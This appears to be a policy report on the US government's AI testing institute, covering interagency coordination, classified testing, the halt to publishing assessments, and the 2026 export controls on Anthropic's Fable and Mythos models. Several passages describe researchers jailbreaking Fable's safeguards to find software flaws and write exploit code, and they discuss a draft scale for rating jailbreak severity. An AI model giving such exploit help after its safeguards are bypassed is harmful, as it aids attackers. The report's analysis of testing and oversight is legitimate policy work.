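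A proposed reorganization also put Homeland Security's part at risk. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was an obvious choice for the job because it had written a report in 2024 on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have dissolved the office and divided its work among other parts of the department. Experts can keep doing the same work after such a move, but it becomes less clear who is responsible for it.

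Classified tests may be less essential for biological and chemical weapons than for nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant biology and chemistry is published in scientific journals, and no law automatically classifies it as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons information. The institute can therefore learn a good deal from unclassified tests. Classified tests are most useful when they draw on intelligence about what a particular group or government is trying to do.

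### Sharing results with the institute

Agencies had to send test results to the institute within 30 days of a test's completion, even if they had only paid for the test, so they could not avoid the duty by hiring a contractor or a university. They could, however, delay by treating a long project as unfinished. For example, the NNSA had to send the results of the Claude pilot by the end of March 2025 if it considered the pilot complete at the end of February, but possibly not until later if it considered the pilot the first stage of continuing work.

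Anthropic does not mention the institute in its account of the nuclear work, although Biden had told the Energy Department to coordinate closely with the institute. The institute may have received the results through classified channels or had little to do with the project.

The rules on classified information, which limited this duty, also create practical obstacles. An official needs a security clearance at the right level and a work-related reason to see the information. Energy has its own clearances for restricted data. The official also needs a secure room and an approved computer network, which a standards agency doesn't provide to most of its staff. If only two people at the institute could read a report, the NNSA could comply with the 30-day rule even though their colleagues who test models for biological risks would learn nothing from the report.

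One solution is to write a second version with the classified information removed, as the NNSA did with its list of warning signs. The memorandum did not require even a short summary, though one giving the model's name and the general level of concern would help the institute decide what to test next.

Companies face similar obstacles. An agency can copy an open-weight model onto a classified network without the developer's agreement, but to test a closed model, it has to persuade the developer to put its most valuable property in a facility that few of the developer's employees may enter. Biden told the Energy Department to prepare "technical and legal tooling" for these transfers. He separately told several security agencies to use faster clearance procedures, where appropriate, to recruit AI experts.

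The institute's May 2026 agreements with developers could have made this easier because they allow testing in classified environments, but NIST's announcement does not show that any such tests have taken place. NIST's notice about the agreements disappeared, likely because White House officials told the institute to remove it while they completed Executive Order 14409, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times.

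NSPM-11 may eventually provide more secure places to test. It gave several White House and security officials until 3 September 2026 to plan advanced computing for national-security agencies. The plan should include an "AI test range", if Congress funds it. Energy and the NSA help with the plan, but Commerce is not named as a participant.

The duty to share results ended with the 2024 memorandum in June 2026, and NSPM-11 contains no equivalent duty. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence must send their testing methods to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, but no agency has to send the institute its findings. Under Executive Order 14409, the agencies share their cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and these recipients may or may not include the institute. The institute can still learn about other agencies' work through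 the TRAINS taskforce, where NIST says evaluators regularly provide feedback, but only if those agencies choose to share it.

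## Coordinating agencies through the TRAINS taskforce

Now that the duty to share test results is gone, the TRAINS taskforce is the main known channel for other agencies' findings to reach the institute. NIST has named the taskforce's first members and the subjects it covers, but has published very little about what the members have done together.

### What NIST announced in November 2024

NIST announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed the 2024 memorandum. The first members came from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health.

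The Energy Department's copy of NIST's notice names the laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, reports that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Argonne, Livermore and Oak Ridge run supercomputers. A small testing office could hardly build such facilities, expertise or computing power on its own.

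NIST assigned the taskforce nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological dangers, hacking, threats to critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, "and more". This goes beyond the institute's own assignment, in which Biden had reserved nuclear risk for the Energy Department and had not mentioned conventional military capabilities. NIST did not explain what it meant by those capabilities. It probably meant the help that a model could give to a hostile army, because the Pentagon was responsible for judging models for the American forces' own use. NIST's list omits system autonomy, which Biden did assign to the institute, though "and more" could cover it.

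The members were to jointly develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess risks, and conduct red-teaming exercises. A joint assessment could be much more useful than separate ones because it could combine, for example, a finding by the institute that a model is good at planning laboratory work with Homeland Security's knowledge of whether any terrorist group has a laboratory.

The 2024 memorandum does not name the taskforce. Biden told several agencies to coordinate with the institute but did not specify how, and NIST presented TRAINS as its way of carrying out that instruction. The omission was an advantage when Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, because there was no clause on TRAINS to cancel. The disadvantage is that no president is publicly known to have ordered any agency to take part.

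The taskforce started two weeks after Trump's election victory. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about the institute's future because Trump planned to repeal the executive order that had led to its creation. He repealed the order, but the taskforce continued.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a member of the taskforce, named its two representatives in a December 2024 article (PNNL, 2024). They were Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja saw the taskforce as a chance for experts to evaluate models "before they are deployed". Hodas hoped to learn enough about new models' strengths and weaknesses to say which safeguards they might need. The laboratory is not publicly known to have reported since then how many models, if any, its staff saw.

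### Who has joined since

On 4 May 2026, NIST added a note to its founding notice saying that TRAINS had "continued to expand" under CAISI and now had participants from "more than 10 agencies". The note did not name the new agencies.

The size of the increase depends on what counts as an agency. The founding members came from five departments, so at least six agencies joined later if each department counts as one. Counting the institute, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the NSA and CISA separately gives seven founding agencies and at least four later ones. NIST probably did not count the ten laboratories as agencies, since outside organizations operate them for the Energy Department. Including them would also have given the taskforce more than ten members from the start, whereas NIST said that it had grown.

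Two months earlier, a set of NIST slides titled *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) had listed only the founding members as "current members": the institute, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), the Department of Energy, the Pentagon, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Someone probably copied an old list onto the slide, though four or more agencies may have joined in those two months.

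The institute's description of its partners is the best clue to which agencies joined the taskforce later. Its examples include the White House science office and the intelligence community, so the science office is the most likely addition. The mention of the intelligence community is less informative because it includes the NSA, an original member. No public list includes the State Department or the Treasury, although the Treasury would have been an obvious addition after Trump gave it work on AI testing in June 2026.

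Adding agencies to TRAINS also does not guarantee that they have staff to contribute. According to Horizon, by mid-2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. It also seems to have lost standing at the White House. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from the government's newest AI security project. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was still absent a month later, and that experts warned the new group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. TRAINS includes CISA, so on paper it is better equipped for that work than the White House group.

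### How other agencies take part in tests

When NIST announced the institute's May 2026 agreements with developers, it wrote that evaluators from across the government "may participate in evaluations" and "regularly provide feedback" through the TRAINS taskforce.

Suppose a developer gives the institute a new model with reduced safeguards three weeks before release. The institute could invite an NSA hacking specialist to examine the model's attacks and a Livermore biologist to judge its answers about pathogens. Neither agency would have to negotiate with the developer first. The specialists would see the model while there was still time to change it, and the developer would deal with one main contact.

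It is not publicly known how closely practice resembles this. "May participate" means only that outside evaluators are allowed to take part. The claim about regular feedback is better evidence that they do, although NIST did not say how many tests or evaluators were involved. NIST also did not say whether a developer can reject an evaluator, whether evaluators use the model themselves or only see the results, or whether their feedback reaches the company.

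NIST called TRAINS "a group of interagency experts", which suggests that its participants are mostly specialists. Specialists are well suited to designing tests, but they usually cannot commit their agency's money or decide which models it will test next.

The arrangement is most valuable to agencies that have no access of their own to unreleased models. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA may need it less in future because of the framework they designed under Executive Order 14409. Two of the three are founding members of TRAINS, so they could tell the institute what they learn, but the order does not require them to use the taskforce.

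A developer could now receive separate requests to test the same model, one from the institute and one under the framework. In NSPM-11, the White House anticipated a similar problem with partnerships to protect AI companies from theft and attack. It told agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with industry "when practicable", but named no forum for doing so. TRAINS could serve as that forum if the security agencies wanted it to.

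### The group for the government's own AI

Section 6 of the 2024 memorandum created another interagency body, the AI National Security Coordination Group. It dealt with AI that the government itself runs on "national security systems", such as computers used for intelligence work, military command and classified information.

If the Army wanted to put a chatbot on a classified network, the Coordination Group would consider whether the Army and the CIA approve such software in compatible ways, while TRAINS would consider whether the chatbot could help someone attack a power station.

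| | TRAINS | Coordination Group |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | NIST announcement of 20 November 2024 | Section 6 of the 2024 memorandum |
| Leaders | The institute | Chief AI officers of the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| First members | The institute, two Pentagon bodies, Energy and ten laboratories, Homeland Security and CISA, National Institutes of Health | Chief AI officers of State, Defense, Justice, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House budget office, the intelligence director's office, the CIA, the NSA and two other intelligence agencies |
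| Subject | Dangers from advanced AI models | The government's own AI on national security systems |
| Expected work | Benchmarks, joint tests and risk assessments | Compatible policies, training, best practices and faster purchasing |
| Reports | None announced | Annual joint report to the national security adviser |
| Last known status | Active in May 2026 | No presidential mandate since 5 June 2026 |

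The Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and Homeland Security were listed as members of both the TRAINS taskforce and the Coordination Group. Commerce was not listed as a member of the Coordination Group, although Biden let the chief AI officer of any agency on the Committee on National Security Systems join the group as a full member. That committee sets security policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems.

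The members had 45 days, until 8 December 2024, to form the group. By 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office, they had to set up a committee on hiring AI experts. Their first annual report, on making agencies' AI systems work together, was due on 24 October 2025. Biden did not require them to publish anything, and it is not publicly known whether the group met, set up the committee or wrote the report.

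The taskforce probably no longer meets under that name. Its legal basis ended with the 2024 memorandum, and NSPM-11 does not create a successor. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. A committee for harmonizing policies fits the old approach better.

Much of the group's work continued in other hands, however. The White House divided it up in NSPM-11:

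- The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on governing AI in these systems.
- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to speed up their purchases of advanced models.
- The intelligence director and the Pentagon had until the same day to develop and implement an AI curriculum for national-security staff.
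- The intelligence director, the Pentagon, Energy and the NSA had until then to start exchanges through which agencies can share data and models.
- The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had until then to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts.

The committee is the closest thing to a successor, since it already existed and now co-writes the main policy. Officials can also meet in the Chief AI Officers Council, which the Federal Chief Information Officer chairs. The CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* describes it as a forum on the development and use of AI across the federal government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has a seat, but the council is not specifically for national security systems.

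The Coordination Group is also easy to confuse with a body the White House announced in July 2026, which news reports called a "coordination group" too. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the new body's members are leading AI developers and providers of essential services, who share information about software vulnerabilities to avoid duplicating each other's work. It grew out of Executive Order 14409 and is unrelated to the 2024 memorandum.

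### Signs of real coordination

A taskforce coordinates agencies if they change their plans because of it, which monthly meetings alone don't guarantee. For example, the NSA might drop a test that the institute is already running, or the Department of Energy might lend the institute a chemist for a week. If TRAINS were failing, three agencies might test the same model for hacking capabilities while none tested it for chemical weapons capabilities, or a developer might get contradictory advice from two agencies. Outsiders would probably not hear about any of this, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

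TRAINS has not published a charter, a full list of members or a schedule of meetings. NIST's announcements are the only official account of the taskforce's purpose. A public charter would be a good start, and it could state who belongs to TRAINS, how often they meet, who decides which models to test first and what happens when members disagree.

No budget for the taskforce is public. Members contribute their own people and equipment, which is cheap and quick to set up, but a member under pressure can withdraw its people without asking anyone. A modest shared fund, enough to pay for computing or a few full-time staff, would make the joint work less vulnerable to such withdrawals.

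The institute's authority is weak. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director", a modest position for the chair of a group that includes the Pentagon. The institute is assigned to coordinate other agencies, but the assignment does not oblige them to cooperate. In its account of the Action Plan, NIST counts "seventeen taskings" for the institute (probably the 16 recommendations, with the repeated one counted twice) and includes interagency coordination among them. The careers page still lists this work under the new name.

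Joint products would be the most convincing evidence of coordination, because NIST promised them. No benchmark, risk assessment or red-teaming report is publicly known to carry the taskforce's name. UK AISI is the partner that appears most often in the institute's published model tests. The two worked together on o1, whose results came out a month after TRAINS began, and on Kimi K3 in July 2026. This comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAINS, since its members handle secrets and a joint nuclear assessment would never appear on NIST's website. Secrecy explains the missing benchmarks less well, because the institute has published unclassified work on benchmarks with a private company and could presumably do the same with the National Institutes of Health.

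The ten practices for AI incidents that the institute, the NSA's center and CISA published in October 2026 come closest to a public result of TRAINS. All three belong to the taskforce and may have met through it, but no public account credits it. Horizon also cites reports that the NSA's center works with the institute on evaluations, but the two offices could equally have arranged that without a taskforce.

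In June 2026, Trump set up a separate process for several agencies to test models' hacking abilities with classified information, although TRAINS already brought two of the three lead agencies together with the institute. His advisers may have wanted the Treasury in charge because of the danger to banks, or a group that answered more directly to the White House. The decision is a bad sign for TRAINS, because they evidently did not think the testing had to go through it.

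The public record shows that the institute set up the taskforce and enlarged it, and that experts from other agencies give feedback on its tests. It is not publicly known whether they have ever completed a joint risk assessment.

### Proposals for a formal lead

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), published exactly a year after TRAINS was founded, recommended that the government designate CAISI as its interagency lead for AI risks. This implies that chairing the taskforce had not given the institute that role.

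CNAS argued that the government was "playing catch-up" because a handful of companies had most of the technical expertise, and that these companies lacked knowledge of national security and had little commercial reason to manage the risks. CNAS therefore wanted CAISI to be the government's center of technical expertise on AI, with enough money to do the job. It considered the Action Plan a good foundation, but one that left "open questions around implementation and authorities".

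It also proposed a second body, an AI National Security working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, to strengthen coordination on AI risks and report regularly to Congress. The science office would work with CAISI and other agencies on a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

Having two bodies makes sense because CAISI has people who can test a model but cannot settle a dispute between the Pentagon and the Energy Department. White House officials, who have no testing laboratory, can settle such disputes. The regular reports would also give Congress information that TRAINS has never had to provide.

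The plan's weakness is that the "interagency lead" could have no real authority. If the NSA refused to share a result, CAISI would still have to ask the White House to intervene, and the plan would work only if someone there cared enough to do so. Horizon notes that Executive Order 14409 assigns no role to the National Security Council, and that the council's cyber staff reportedly were not central to the drafting. A working group that depended on the council might therefore have had little influence in 2026.

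Trump has not publicly adopted the proposal, and his decisions of June 2026 went against it. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others in industry objected to placing evaluations inside an intelligence agency. They wanted a civilian agency to do them and CAISI to have a more central role. Companies have an interest in dealing with an office that cannot punish them, but they also know from experience how the institute runs its tests.

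Different agencies could also take the lead on different risks. In mid-2025, according to Horizon, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence community could evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Energy's laboratories would be a strong choice, since they have the scientists, the secure facilities and some experience with Claude. They would also need pre-release access to models from every major developer. The institute already has agreements for such access with five companies, so the laboratories would have to negotiate their own or keep working through the institute.

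## Reporting the findings and using them in decisions

Biden's 2024 memorandum directed the institute to report its findings to developers, the national security adviser, other agencies and, once a year, the President. The institute could also publish them, and often did until White House officials told it to stop in June 2026. That month, the administration took Anthropic's newest models off the market and delayed one from OpenAI. The institute ran tests in both cases, but others made the decisions.

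### What developers learn

Most of what outsiders know about the feedback comes from the companies that receive it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in July 2026 that US officials had tested GPT-5.6 and flagged concerns. "We made many changes through the process," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’*. He is not known to have listed the changes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials found a serious flaw or many small ones.

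In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give "designated government partners" earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It would assign technical staff to work with government testers, tell officials quickly about significant ways around the safeguards, and share the fixes so that officials could test them too. Feedback would continue after a model's release, when users find many of the weaknesses. Anthropic mentions the institute among the offices it had worked with but does not say which office would be the designated partner.

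### What reaches the White House

The 2024 memorandum required the institute to send its pre-release findings to the national security adviser. That duty ended with the memorandum on 5 June 2026, and it is not known whether the institute ever sent them. A week later, officials had to decide whether Anthropic's newest models could stay on the market. No public presidential instruction gave the institute a way to present its findings to them, so it had to rely on meetings and on its superiors in the Commerce Department.

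It is also unclear whether the institute wrote its first yearly report to the President, due in July 2025. It had tested enough models by then to fill one. But seven weeks before the deadline, Lutnick had left the reports out of his list of the institute's duties, so the staff may have dropped the task. Or they may have sent a report that nobody outside the government has seen. Congress could find out by asking whether and when the institute delivered the report, and the answer would not reveal any findings.

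### The halt to public reports

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to people familiar with the matter. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction the week after Trump signed the order, in an article that the Hindustan Times carried. The institute continued to test models and work with other agencies.

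The stated reason explains a short pause better than a long one. Officials finished the order's voluntary framework in August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the institute had not resumed publishing. The order covers only hacking, so it also does not explain why the institute should not publish findings on what models can do in biology or chemistry.

Some officials suspected another motive for the halt, which they saw as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Some were also upset about his growing influence. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that "the entire administration is working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

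OpenAI was among the companies that lobbied officials to preserve the institute's power. It also published a policy proposal to give the institute more money and responsibilities. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing, whichever office ran it, could slow the release of new models.

The institute and UK AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the halt was not complete, and the Associated Press' statement that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is a little too strong. The White House may have exempted Chinese models or approved this report separately. The institute is not known to have published a report focused on an American model since the halt.

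Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. Those interested included a Republican, Senator Budd, whose letter cited reports of the halt. In November, the White House answered the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute with only a general statement about Trump's AI policy.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations that defend computer networks.

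On Thursday, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got around some of Fable's safeguards, according to a Politico report summarized in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Accounts of the next day differ. Administration officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it, with no earlier warning of a national security threat.

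At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Although the order was formally an export restriction, the company had to switch both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

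Export controls were an awkward tool for this. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the rules mostly cover the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. When a user abroad types a question into Fable, the user receives an answer, but the model stays on a server. It is unclear whether the export is the answer, the model or the ability to do something dangerous.

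The restrictions ended in stages:

- On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners".
- On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic made Fable 5 available again, after 19 days offline.

### Who decided, and what the institute had tested

The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Transformer attributes the decision to "a war of influence" among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department issued the order, apparently had less influence.

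Transformer also repeats Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the early discussions. Chris Fall, who led the institute at the time, is not on it. He reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

The institute seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic switched it off. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch. It did not say which part of the US government was involved or how many of those hours the government contributed.

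During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. The company says the classifier works in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, which overstates the precision of Anthropic's claim.) According to Anthropic, the institute's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

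The statement suggests that the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had led to the shutdown. But it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in saying so, and the institute had instructions not to publish its assessments. Anthropic also does not say when the researchers tested the old safeguards, so they may have reached their view only after the order.

### Did the tests affect the export controls?

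There is little sign that the institute's findings influenced the decision to impose the controls. Officials mostly attributed that decision to their loss of trust in Anthropic, and testing a model cannot show whether its developer is trustworthy. One senior official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Others complained that Anthropic had released Fable before the government had set up the review process under Trump's new order (The Decoder, *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*).

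Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the same technique. Anthropic disputed this and said the White House had never raised it with the company. If the suspicion was well founded, officials may have had a better reason to act than the public evidence suggests. The institute's tests could not have confirmed that suspicion.

The institute could have helped determine how much the technique added to what attackers could already do. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter that made a similar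 argument and asked the government to lift the controls.

Anthropic's comparison serves the company's interests, but it is fairly convincing because other researchers with Amazon's report could repeat it. Amazon's warning still deserved attention because Amazon had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. The institute regularly compares models on hacking tasks, and a quick comparison before the order could have shown officials whether they were dealing with an emergency.

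The findings probably mattered more when officials lifted the controls. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The institute was the obvious choice to assess those safeguards for him. Four days after the letter, he announced on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

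But in his final letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick emphasized Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Politics also helped, as Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, add that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reduced friction by staying in the background.

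### When is a jailbreak serious enough to act?

The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It wrote that if any jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, the industry could hardly release new models.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common scale. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

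1. How much more can an attacker do with it than with tools that are already available?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique would get a low score on the first question. The scale would also give the institute something definite to report, and officials could decide in advance what score justifies a recall. But developers are writing the scale, and they have an interest in a high threshold. The institute could reduce this problem by scoring jailbreaks itself.

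### The delay and approval of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Washenko (2026) reported the restriction on 25 June in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*. OpenAI confirmed the next day that a small group of approved partners would get a preview. In the week of 6 July, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release, and OpenAI released it on 9 July.

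The Commerce Department authorized the release of GPT-5.6, according to a Reuters report summarized in Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. The White House officially denies that it approves models, on the grounds that companies submit them voluntarily. That denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's use of "approve" for Fable nine days before OpenAI's launch. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but when the request came, the government was still keeping a competitor's best public model offline.

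Outlook Business reports that the clearance was granted under a new regulatory framework. But officials did not finish the framework until August, so they must have improvised at least part of this review.

The institute had a clearer role here than in the Anthropic case. It ran more tests between the preview and the general release, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to an Axios report summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The report and Altman's remarks together suggest that the government tested the model, raised concerns, got changes and then cleared it. But Altman referred only to "US officials", so some of the concerns may have come from the NSA or another agency.

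This is fairly good evidence that the tests affected the model, but weaker evidence that they affected the decision to release it. It is not publicly known what result would have led officials to extend the delay, or whether the institute recommended a release. The original request came before these additional tests, and no public account attributes it to an earlier finding by the institute.

OpenAI objected to the government's choice of customers more than to the tests. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The distinction is useful because the institute's tests can show that a model is dangerous if misused, but not which power company or bank should get early access.

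### Was the institute sidelined?

Transformer concluded in July 2026 that the institute "has been sidelined" and was only "peripherally involved" in both decisions. Reports by Engadget, Outlook Business and Jacobs describe a larger role, in which the institute tested GPT-5.6 before its release and Fable's safeguards before Fable returned.

These accounts mostly describe different things. Transformer looked at who had the power to decide, while the others described who did the technical work. The institute was central to the testing but had little influence on the decisions, especially the one to impose the export controls. But Transformer also cites reports that the institute would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing.

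The institute's tests were one of the last steps before the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI took them seriously enough to send its own experts, so "sidelined" is too strong for that case. The word seems fair for the shutdown of Fable. Officials took the model away from users worldwide, and there is no public evidence that they first asked their own testing office how dangerous Amazon's discovery was.

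### Secrecy and outside checking

Officials have good reasons to keep some findings secret. If the institute had published Amazon's technique on 12 June, anyone with access to a similar model could have tried it before Anthropic had a fix. An unfavorable preliminary result could also unfairly harm a company like Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks before the shutdown.

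The reasons for withholding findings apply mainly to technical details and to the period before a flaw is fixed. They do not justify hiding which models the institute tested, when it tested them or what it concluded. The institute's reports on o1 and Kimi K3 gave scores and described the tests without explaining how to carry out an attack.

The Fable dispute shows a drawback of secrecy. The government did not publish its order, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Almost everything the public learned about the technical question came from the company and from outside security experts. The institute could have given a more impartial opinion, but the public got only Anthropic's account of the institute's view.

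Secrecy also makes it harder to find flaws in the tests. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the correct flight. A test like that can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Other researchers can point out such a flaw only if they know how the institute ran the test.

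Critics also worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened to the institute's reports. But if officials changed an unpublished report, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

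The independent assessments that the Federation of American Scientists wants would be a compromise for the classified cyber tests. Federally funded research centers would do the assessments, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The Federation admits that the extra step would take time and resources, which could be a problem when officials have only a few weeks before a release.

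Independent experts could catch technical errors this way without exposing secrets. The public would still have to trust people whose work it cannot see, so the institute should also publish a short notice after each test, once the developer has fixed any urgent problem. A notice on Fable could have stated when the institute tested the safeguards, whether it considered them adequate and whether it advised a recall. This information would have helped the public judge the shutdown and given attackers almost nothing they could use.

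## Leadership, money and legal authority

When officials forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market in June 2026, the institute's director had been in his job for about two months. The institute had about $15 million for the year, and no law required anyone to follow its advice. It still tested models, but it was poorly placed to do everything that two presidents and a commerce secretary had asked of it.

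### The directors

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director in early 2024, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly oversaw the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. She left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

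News reports on the later changes name no director for the next fourteen months. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* counts three testing chiefs lost "in about a year" by July 2026, but one of them must be either Kelly, who had been gone for 17 months, or someone the article doesn't name. All of the institute's assignments with deadlines under the 2024 memorandum fell due during those fourteen months, so it is hard to say who was responsible for them.

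In April 2026, the job went to Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, who held it for four days. The Associated Press writes that officials fired him. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that they asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company, whose products Trump had told agencies to stop using two months earlier.

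It is reasonable to object to a developer's former employee running the office that tests its models. But the government usually handles such conflicts of interest by keeping the official out of decisions about the former employer, and the White House is not known to have tried that. Excluding people with ties to Anthropic also shrinks an already small pool of candidates, because much of the expertise in testing frontier models is in the companies that build them. The institute's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, for example, previously led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend.

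Chris Fall took over about a week later. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, useful experience for an office that relies on Energy's laboratories. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the administration did not explain it. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start. If so, Burns is the only director since Kelly whom the administration is known to have meant to keep.

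Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST only on 30 June and was still learning to run that agency. His rank may help the institute in disputes inside the Commerce Department, but he cannot give it his full attention. By July he was evaluating candidates for the permanent post. The Associated Press reported in November that the post was still vacant, and no later appointment is known.

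### Ten million dollars or fifteen

The Associated Press puts the institute's budget at $10 million a year, and Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026. Both figures are right. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The institute also got a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. The appropriation and half of the loan make

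$10 million + ($10 million / 2) = $15 million.

The extra money is temporary, and the institute presumably has to repay at least some of it. Without another source, its budget will fall to the amount Congress appropriates.

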